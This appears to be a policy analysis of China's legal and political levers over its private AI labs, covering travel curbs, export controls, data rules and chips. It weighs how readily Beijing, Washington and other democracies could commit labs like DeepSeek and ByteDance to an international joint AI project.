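In March 2026 officials barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while they investigated the company's sale to Meta. Order No. 841 did not yet exist, so officials probably relied on the national-security ground in the 2012 law. Manus has since separated from Meta, which removed the apparent reason for the ban, but there is no public confirmation that officials have lifted it.

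The Manus case also affected MiroMind, an AI start-up founded by Chen Tianqiao, who made his fortune in online games. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Billionaire Overhauls AI Startup After Warning on Manus* (2026) reports Chen as saying that regulators sent queries after the Manus sale. MiroMind then barred its Chinese and American businesses from sharing information or code, and kept the movement of staff, data and assets between them to a minimum. Chen called this a regrettable but necessary model for other companies.

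From 12 May MiroMind also suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, with no date for resuming them. It had moved some staff to Singapore to divide its operations, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao's MiroMind halts China services*. So the regulators' queries did not stop all staff from moving, and MiroMind seems to have set most of the limits itself. It is unclear from Chen's account whether these changes satisfied the regulators.

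On 26 May Bloomberg reported broader travel controls in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission.

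By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This presumably makes executives who get permission to travel more likely to come back.

### What is unconfirmed

The evidence for the approval system comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Other accounts mostly repeat Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and officials have published no rule or list of names.

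The legal basis is therefore unclear. Officials may have classed the selected people as holders of state secrets, or they may be relying on window guidance. They could enforce even unwritten guidance by using the 2012 law to impose an exit ban on anyone who tried to leave without approval.

It is also unclear how widely firms are holding employees' passports. The Next Web says Bloomberg reported that private firms other than DeepSeek are collecting them, but the Straits Times article describes only travel approval at private firms and mentions held passports only at state-owned ones.

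The Next Web suggests that the controls could affect several thousand researchers, but gives no source for the figure. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the rules covered. They said that only "several" people had received the notice about families, and that officials planned to add more names over time. Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, found few studies of the country's exit controls in general, and most of those deal only with bans on citizens who already hold passports.

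### Where Chinese AI researchers work

A growing share of the world's best AI researchers train and work in China. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, about 47 percent of them had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Over the same period, the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent.

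DeepSeek relies heavily on researchers who never left China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote its papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

Chinese researchers who settled in the United States have mostly stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions.

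Fewer Chinese AI researchers may now be moving to the United States. The Next Web, apparently drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reports that migration of AI talent to the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That figure seems to cover people of all nationalities, so it is weak evidence about Chinese researchers.

All of these figures predate the approval system, so they cannot measure its effect, but they suggest that Beijing was not facing a mass departure of researchers. The controls make more sense as protection against losing a few people who know a lab's unreleased work, or a whole team, as when Manus moved to Singapore.

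### Can controls make researchers productive?

An approval rule can keep engineers in China, but it can't stop them from resigning, joining a Chinese competitor or putting in less effort. Researchers who hold state secrets also face limits on changing jobs, which could make things worse by keeping unhappy people in posts they want to leave.

Controls don't necessarily ruin a lab, either. DeepSeek released a strong new model in April 2026, about a year after its staff reportedly gave up their passports. It may have done well because it has plenty of money, talented staff and a founder they want to work for. Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

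Officials apply the controls once a researcher's work is important, which may also push younger people who want an international career to leave early. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* raises this possibility, and adds that Chinese researchers overseas may decide not to come home.

The larger harm to China could be that exit restrictions discourage researchers abroad from returning. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to run a generously funded institute in Beijing. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a researcher with a similar offer today would have to consider that accepting it might mean losing the freedom to leave. It also compares today's returnees with nuclear scientists who came home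 after 1949 and were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. That comparison is more a warning about the distant future than a description of present conditions, but people choosing where to raise a family may think that far ahead.

ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) describes the views of Li, a scholar at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Li thinks elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the connections and money to move, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. That fits American visa restrictions better than Beijing's approval system, which targets the elite first. Li also says restrictions stop the movement of "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge people pass on by working together. This applies to both countries' restrictions, because Chinese labs also lose some of that knowledge when their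 best staff can't visit foreign colleagues.

If a joint project were based abroad, Beijing could use the controls to decide person by person which Chinese researchers took part, and could keep their families in China. If it were based in China, Beijing could keep its own researchers close, but the project would probably also want to recruit Chinese scientists working in America or Europe, and they would have to trust that they could leave again.

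## What would Beijing have to do to put an AI lab into a joint project?

Travel controls are one of several barriers Beijing has put around its AI labs, and it would have to lift most of them to put a lab into a joint project. Suppose China signs a treaty for a project in Singapore, promising that DeepSeek and ByteDance's model team will each contribute 50 researchers, their best unreleased model with its training code and data, and time on 10,000 AI chips.

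DeepSeek is an onshore company controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. ByteDance's team belongs to a group with a Cayman parent and mostly foreign shareholders. If Liang agreed, Beijing could probably deliver DeepSeek's contribution within a few months. ByteDance's contribution would take longer, because some of its staff and chips are abroad.

### Researchers

China's Labour Contract Law requires an employee's written agreement to change a contract, so neither lab could send 50 people to Singapore without their consent. Some of those who agreed would then need official approval to travel, and the government has published no deadline for deciding. If the leadership wanted the project, officials could presumably approve everyone in days.

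Researchers who disliked the assignment could change employers. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli left DeepSeek to lead Xiaomi's AI division, Guo Daya joined ByteDance for much higher pay, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent. It argues that DeepSeek raised outside money mainly to keep its staff, because it needed a formal valuation to price their share options. A joint project that paid less than these companies would lose people too.

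ByteDance also employs AI researchers in Singapore and the United States, some of whom are not Chinese citizens. They could join a joint project without Beijing's permission, but the threat of an exit ban would put little pressure on them if they refused.

### Model weights and code

DeepSeek has already published much of what a partner would want. Its V4 release of April 2026 consists of two open-weight models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). A joint project could therefore start from V4 without asking permission. American government evaluators judged the larger model, V4-Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading American models, a wider gap than DeepSeek had acknowledged. An American partner might therefore care more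 about how DeepSeek keeps its costs down. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computing per token as its predecessor when processing a million tokens of text.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese labs that release their models' weights still keep back their training data, data-preparation pipelines and training code. ByteDance publishes less than DeepSeek. It released a 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025 but has generally kept its strongest Doubao models closed.

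The commerce ministry's October proposal would require a licence to export a leading model's core technology, including its weights, source code and key checkpoints (saved copies from training). A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten. V4-Pro has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations. The ranking test is easier to meet, because the draft doesn't say who would do the ranking and a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough. Exporting an unreleased successor to V4 would probably require a licence.

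Under the State Council's rules on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the signed contract. The proposal offers a quicker route. In answers reprinted by IT之家, the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and for joint research that uses overseas resources. It also promised extra help with exports for technology sharing among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted in 2025. A joint project might qualify as either joint research or technology sharing. But "using overseas resources" more naturally describes a Chinese company drawing on foreign labs than one handing over its best model, so a lab would want written confirmation.

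Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Six days after the requirement began, state-linked media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had been approved, but Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the claim as unverified. Even if it is true, six days is a poor guide to how long approval would take for an unreleased model, because DeepSeek publishes its main models anyway.

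ByteDance's case was at the other, slower extreme. More than five years passed between Beijing's restriction on TikTok's type of algorithm and the licence to the new American-owned company, though Washington caused much of the delay.

The new rules could also complicate ByteDance's ordinary work. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at code sharing within a corporate group. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the changes may affect internal technology sharing and cross-border research. ByteDance might have to register exchanges between its own engineers in Beijing and Singapore, even before it shared anything with the project.

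### Training data

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in the Cyber Policy Portal's translation, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval. A research project is neither kind of body, but the article would matter if a partner's court or regulator demanded the project's records, or if the treaty gave its inspectors enforcement powers.

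The ban seems to cover all types of data, according to Mondaq's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data*. A breach can cost up to 5 million yuan (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law*, 2021). Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law does not say which authority gives approval. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, thinks approval is needed only if no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocal arrangement applies, but the law's wording does not clearly make that exception. The founding states could avoid the dispute by naming the authority in their treaty and having it approve defined exchanges in advance.

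Data-export assessments would affect the research itself. Under the CAC's rules, a company needs one before it sends abroad any "important data", or, within a year, personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. The Straits Times summarises important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if officials have told them to or published a notice saying it is. Most text that a lab collects from the public web would probably pass, but records of what users typed into a chatbot might not.

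An assessment takes up to 57 working days, or longer for complicated cases. The provincial office has five days to check the file, then the CAC has seven to accept it and 45 to decide. Approval lasts three years.

The labs could avoid this by keeping the data in China, training there and sending only the finished model to Singapore, but the October proposal would treat the model as a separate export, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A model trained on important data could need a licence even if the data never left China. The draft makes an exception if the important data are legally public, or if they make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the lab meets several safety conditions. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive information on matters such as national security and the economy.

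The labs have their own reasons to withhold data. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and American partners could check that claim if they saw DeepSeek's training data. ByteDance would have to explain to Douyin's users why it had sent their videos to a foreign project, and China's personal information law generally requires users' separate consent before a company sends their personal data abroad.

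### Computing power

Researchers in Singapore could use the chips remotely, so the chips could stay where they are. Inside China, Beijing could pressure the labs to provide time on their own chips, or it could use state-funded data centres. The government has directed new state-funded centres to use domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, so partners using those centres would probably get Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend. DeepSeek and Huawei have since begun developing programming tools for Ascend together, according to Khaleej Times, so the chips may be easier to use by the time a project starts.

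Beijing could get better chips faster by letting in some of the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. American licence conditions might still restrict how a joint project used them.

ByteDance has most of its H200 allowance abroad and reportedly rents computing power in Malaysia. Beijing could tell the company to give the project time on those machines. But their operators are subject to local law, and some will need American permission once the 90-day grace period in the new US rule ends. The United States could grant that permission if it were a partner in the project, but otherwise it could cut off part of ByteDance's contribution.

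### Control of the company

A project could contract with DeepSeek or ByteDance for staff, models and computing time without owning either lab. At DeepSeek, Liang has nearly all the votes, so his agreement would be enough. If he refused, Beijing could hold up DeepSeek's Shanghai listing, as it did with Ant's share sale, or its product approvals, but expropriation would require a new statute. At ByteDance, Beijing could pressure managers in China, but the Cayman parent's board would also have to agree.

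A licence from each lab would be safer than putting the models into a new, jointly owned company, which a partner might prefer. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters must now register any transfer abroad of a listed technology's ownership, and any change that gives its Chinese owner a foreign controller. Proposed controls on biotechnology go further. They would ban a Chinese company from assigning certain drug platforms to a new company abroad but would let it license them, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The AI entries contain no such ban, but the drafting suggests that officials are more comfortable when ownership stays in China.

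### The two labs compared

| Asset | Lab | Power Beijing could use | Who must agree | Main risk | Comparable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | DeepSeek | Travel approval | Travel authorities, each researcher | Resignations or little effort | State-backed Wu Dao project: 8 months to a large model |
| | ByteDance | Travel approval for staff in China | The same, plus staff abroad | Staff abroad decline | Chip-machine recruitment: 6 years to a prototype |
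| Weights and code | DeepSeek | Export licence | Commerce and science ministries, Liang | Officials refuse to release the newest model | Registration in October 2026: 6 days |
| | ByteDance | Export licence | The same ministries, ByteDance's board | Dispute over code the group shares | TikTok's algorithm: over 5 years |
| Training data | DeepSeek | Data-export assessment | CAC | DeepSeek withholds files | Up to 57 working days |
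| | ByteDance | Data-export assessment | CAC, users | Personal data in the files | Up to 57 working days, perhaps extended |
| Computing power | DeepSeek | Import approval, window guidance | Chinese import officials, Washington for Nvidia chips | Weaker domestic chips | First H200 deliveries: 8 months after Washington agreed to sales |
| | ByteDance | Window guidance | Foreign operators, Washington | Loss of overseas chips | American grace period: 90 days |
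| Corporate control | DeepSeek | Pressure over its listing | Liang | Liang refuses | Ant's restructuring: over 2½ years |
| | ByteDance | Pressure on managers, or a move to a new Chinese company | Cayman board | Foreign shareholders sue | Alipay's transfer: about 2 years |

If everyone agreed, the paperwork for DeepSeek could take about 12 weeks, or less with an automatic licence, because Beijing could process the data assessment and the technology licence at the same time. It would not need new legislation, since the CAC and the commerce ministry can change their own rules and Article 36 already allows for approval. But the leadership would have to coordinate several agencies, and each would take some blame if a secret leaked.

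The times in the last column are rough guides, since none of these cases involved giving a lab's work to foreign governments.

### The chip-machine programme

Beijing has pooled companies, institutes and engineers before, to develop a machine that makes advanced chips. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation, based largely on unnamed sources, of the secret programme. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch the finest circuits, and it has never sold one to a customer in China, so the Chinese government set out to build its own. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes that involves thousands of engineers.

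The core team consists of former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home. A state institute in Changchun worked on the optics. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed.

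The team finished a prototype in early 2025. It produces the right kind of light but had not made a working chip by that December. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but it had nothing to copy.

So Beijing can pool talent quickly when it pays well and one company coordinates the work. The account does not mention the state taking over any of the companies. Huawei had its own reason to take part, since Washington had cut it off from American suppliers in 2019. DeepSeek would have less reason to share unreleased work with ByteDance, which hired one of DeepSeek's researchers this year.

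Secrecy would also be a problem in an international project. Some recruits worked under false names, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Foreign partners would want to know who they were working with and what each team was doing. They might also fear that Chinese colleagues would take what they learned to a programme like this one, which relied on knowledge its engineers had gained at ASML.

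### The state AI institutes

Two state-funded institutes offer closer precedents for AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Its founding partners included Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. In October 2020 the academy started Wu Dao, a project that brought together more than 100 researchers, mostly academics. In June 2021 they presented a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

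Wu Dao never became a widely used product, and several of the people behind it went on to build private labs. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, co-founded Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on it, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The academy was good at bringing researchers together but did not keep them once private investors offered them money and control of their own companies.

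Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Shenzhen and Guangdong governments set up in 2018, mainly pooled computing power by building a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. In April 2021 it and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters trained on 2,048 of those chips. That December it presented a 260-billion-parameter model with Baidu. Huawei and Baidu each worked with the laboratory on a separate model and did not combine their research. DeepSeek and ByteDance might also keep their research separate in a joint project, since they would probably be more willing to share a computer than their training code.

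## Could Beijing contribute its labs more easily than a democracy could?

If China and the United States both decided to join the same project, Beijing could probably sign up its labs faster, because fewer people in China can block the leadership's decisions. That advantage matters less once researchers have to do good work, and it could become a handicap when foreign partners ask whether China will keep its promises.

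### Who could say no

In China, the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee could decide whether to contribute the labs. The legislature's Standing Committee would ratify the treaty, and it has no record of voting down agreements the leadership has signed. Courts could not strike down the regulations behind an order to a lab, and the ministries that restrict exports and travel could waive their own rules. An owner who objected would still need those ministries for licences, a share listing and imported chips.

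An American president faces more obstacles. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Republican senator backed a joint-project treaty, President Trump would need 23 Democratic votes. Incoming committee chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies.

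Presidents often avoid a Senate vote by signing executive agreements, but Congress controls federal spending. Since 2011 it has barred NASA, the American space agency, from spending on bilateral projects with China without a security certification made in consultation with the FBI. Congress could easily pass a similar rule for AI.

### What Washington can order a lab to do

The strongest American power over a private lab is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) separates the Act's well-tested uses from its doubtful ones.

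The government regularly uses the Act to move its orders to the front of a company's queue. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make a company accept contracts. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is unclear whether officials can demand something a company does not already make, and the regulations let a company reject such an order unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

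So Washington could probably get a joint project priority access to an existing commercial model. It would have a much weaker case for making a lab train a new model with foreigners or hand over its model weights. It would also have to call the project national defence, which would be awkward if China were a partner. Beijing would face the same difficulty if it used its mobilisation law for a project with the United States.

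The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran through September 2026. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

A president who goes beyond such statutes can quickly lose in court. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. The mills went back to their owners, and the strike went ahead.

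*Youngstown* limits the president more than it limits the government as a whole. Congress can authorise the government to take property, as long as the owner gets just compensation. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property. Truman's lawyers had thought this power too slow to use, and Congress let it lapse in 1953.

Price would be a bigger problem in the United States than in China. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026, about 15 times DeepSeek's and roughly a fifth of annual federal spending. The government could more easily buy a small stake. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about the idea, and that OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent. Chinese state-linked investors hold about the same share of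 DeepSeek, which gives them almost no votes.

Washington can also help labs that want to cooperate. Section 708 of the Act protects competitors from antitrust suits when they work together under an agreement the president initiates. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive option would work, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The second Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. It could help OpenAI and Google pool research but could not force them to.

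### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 shows how an American lab can refuse. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

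Anthropic refused. The administration apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, as Lawfare reported, and turned to the supply-chain label, which lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products on government work. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

In August a California judge struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

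In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Nine months after the ultimatum, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems and had not obtained it on the terms it wanted. Refusing hurt Anthropic, but the company kept its owners and managers and was preparing to list its shares. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have refused a comparable demand and fought the government in court.

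But the case also shows that Washington has its own way of pressuring companies. Rozenshtein notes that other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that a credible threat can be enough without an order. An American government that wanted labs in a joint project might get most of them to join this way, though any one of them could refuse.

### Parliaments can move faster

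Changing the law is harder in the United States than in many democracies because Congress and the president are often at odds. In a parliamentary system, a government with a majority can change the law very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner, Jingye, was planning to close its blast furnaces. The law left the shares with Jingye.

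Six months later the Dutch government found that issuing such an order is easier than controlling a company that operates across borders. It used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker that belongs to China's Wingtech. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, the Chinese unit stopped obeying head office, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November.

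An AI lab with staff and data centres in several countries would pose the same problem for a democracy as ByteDance's foreign operations do for Beijing. Beijing's speed advantage is larger over Washington than over London or The Hague. Once the state had acted, an owner could do little about it in China, unlike in the other three countries.

### Rival agencies and cities

People who expect Beijing to move quickly overestimate how united China's government is. *Policy Making in China* (1988), by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, describes ministries and provinces bargaining for years over energy decisions. Lieberthal later called the system "fragmented authoritarianism". A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders, and a project stalls until they agree or somebody above them steps in.

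The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze was one of their cases. The State Council approved a version in principle in 1984, but the city of Chongqing wanted a higher water level so that large ships could reach its port, and other provinces and ministries also objected. The legislature approved the dam only in 1992, and almost a third of the delegates voted against it or abstained.

Many officials would have interests to protect in a joint project. Hangzhou's government would not want DeepSeek's best people to move to Singapore, and Shanghai's has invested in StepFun. The commerce ministry could delay exports of model weights, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could delay data transfers, and the security services could delay researchers' travel. Similar obstruction may already be holding up Nvidia chips in Hong Kong, although that delay could equally be Beijing's deliberate policy.

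The usual reply is that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the 1980s. Xi has since moved many decisions into Party commissions that he or his close allies lead, including one for cyberspace and, since 2023, one for science and technology. Someone can now overrule agencies that disagree. This is a good reply for anything Xi cares about personally, which would have to include a joint project for China to join at all. It is weaker for the work after China joins, when officials must approve hundreds of trips, file transfers and chip deliveries that no leader has time to check.

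Washington has similar trouble. Days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, his administration tightened chip controls. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration. American agencies argue in public, though, so a foreign partner can at least see the disagreement.

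### Would the researchers really work?

Chinese officials can make a founder sign an agreement, but the founder could still send the joint project the company's second-best model and its least useful engineers. A team working under orders could also keep its best ideas to itself.

History supports this objection less than it first seems to. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led a team that developed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while he was a prisoner. China gathered its scientists in remote research bases and tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. But many of those scientists worked out of conviction, and none of them had a private employer to go to.

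Both programmes also had a fairly clear target, because other countries had already built such weapons. A project trying to surpass the best existing models would rely more on researchers volunteering ideas that nobody knew to ask for. But if its main task were to run safety tests or reproduce known methods, Beijing could check the results, and researchers' reluctance would matter less.

American labs depend on willing staff at least as much as Chinese labs do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Chinese researchers can't easily threaten to leave the country, and Beijing could ask other Chinese companies not to hire them. This gives Beijing a better chance of keeping a team together, but it doesn't make the team enthusiastic. Pay would probably work better than pressure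 for both governments.

### Why partners might trust China less

The best argument against Beijing's advantage comes from economic history. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's government could borrow much more after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because the Crown's power was now limited. The Stuart kings had forced loans on their subjects and stopped repaying when it suited them, so lenders were wary. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. By 1697 the government's debt had grown from about £1 million to nearly £17 million.

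The king had become more creditworthy because he had lost the power to break his promises. Economists call this a credible commitment. Later historians have doubted parts of the story, partly because England's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, but the logic doesn't depend on the timing.

Beijing's control over its labs is a disadvantage in a joint project. The leadership can withdraw DeepSeek in three days, even if adding it took three months, and no court or legislature would stop this. It could recall researchers, cancel export licences or withhold the newest model. Partners who expected this would share less of their own work, so China would have to contribute more to get the same access.

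China could also keep a second lab at home. A company that gave a project its weights and 50 researchers could keep training models with the rest of its staff. The worst precedent is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, much of it disguised as civilian research. China's chip-machine project shows that it too can hide a large research effort for years.

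A democracy could cheat too. The United States built the atomic bomb without telling most of Congress. But a democracy's courts, newspapers and legislators give partners more chances to discover cheating. Chinese employees who wanted to warn a foreign partner would risk prosecution, and the authorities could stop them from leaving the country.

The comparison isn't one-sided, because the institutions that reassure lenders can also alarm treaty partners. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, comes closest to a test. China and the United States each owe about 9 percent of its construction, mostly as components. The United States withdrew in the late 1990s after Congress stopped the funding, and rejoined in 2003. For 2008, Congress gave the project about $11 million of the $160 million the president had requested. China has remained a member since joining in 2003.

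That evidence has limits, since fusion components matter much less to national power than an unreleased AI model does. Still, it suggests that China can be a dependable partner when the work is open, the contribution is physical and its leaders see no reason to leave.

Partners could also ask for things that Beijing can't take back. They would keep any weights and code copied to servers outside China, and they could keep using chips in a third country even if relations broke down. They could release their own work in stages, each after China had delivered its share. These measures would not rule out a hidden lab, which would require inspectors or some way to track where chips go. Tracking will become harder as China makes more of its own chips.

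### Does either government want to?

Beijing may be able to deliver its labs but not want to. It has lately used its powers mostly to keep AI in China, as with the order against the Manus sale and the travel curbs on researchers. The October export list fits this pattern. Officials could reverse all these measures, but a government planning to share its best models would be unlikely to spend a year making them harder to share.

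Most proposals for a joint project avoid this problem. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states enforcing a ban on everyone else. A worldwide ban would need China's cooperation, but the paper explicitly leaves political feasibility aside. The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal, modeled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat, would have the United States and some of its allies found the project. Most European plans for a "CERN for AI" similarly start with EU members and close partners. Neither MacAskill's proposal nor these European plans would require China to contribute labs such as DeepSeek at the start.

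In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different kind of body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. It would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, but it would not train models with other states' labs. Beijing might still find it easier to contribute there than to a project in Singapore, because its researchers and data could stay in China. But Americans would worry about their own files, which would then be within reach of China's intelligence law.

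Talks between the two governments have been about warnings and tests. AI came up in the trade consultations before September's summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the governments agreed to a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House did not say when a separate channel for AI incidents would open or what would count as an incident.

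In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The article does not mention a first session.

Trump and Xi announced no breakthrough when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

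Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Washington is no more willing than Beijing to take part in a joint project.

### If the labs stay private

China's AI labs moved away from nationalisation in 2026, with DeepSeek's founder still in control and Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. Yet much of the talk about Beijing's power assumes that it would use it to merge its labs. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes China starting to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and gathering its best researchers and chips at one giant site, though this was not a firm prediction.

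Writers who expect the labs to stay private have good reasons beyond this year's events. Competition gave China several strong labs at little cost to the state, and the state can already block a sale or a release without owning the labs. The leadership also wants private investment, and taking over the country's most admired start-up would frighten investors in other industries.

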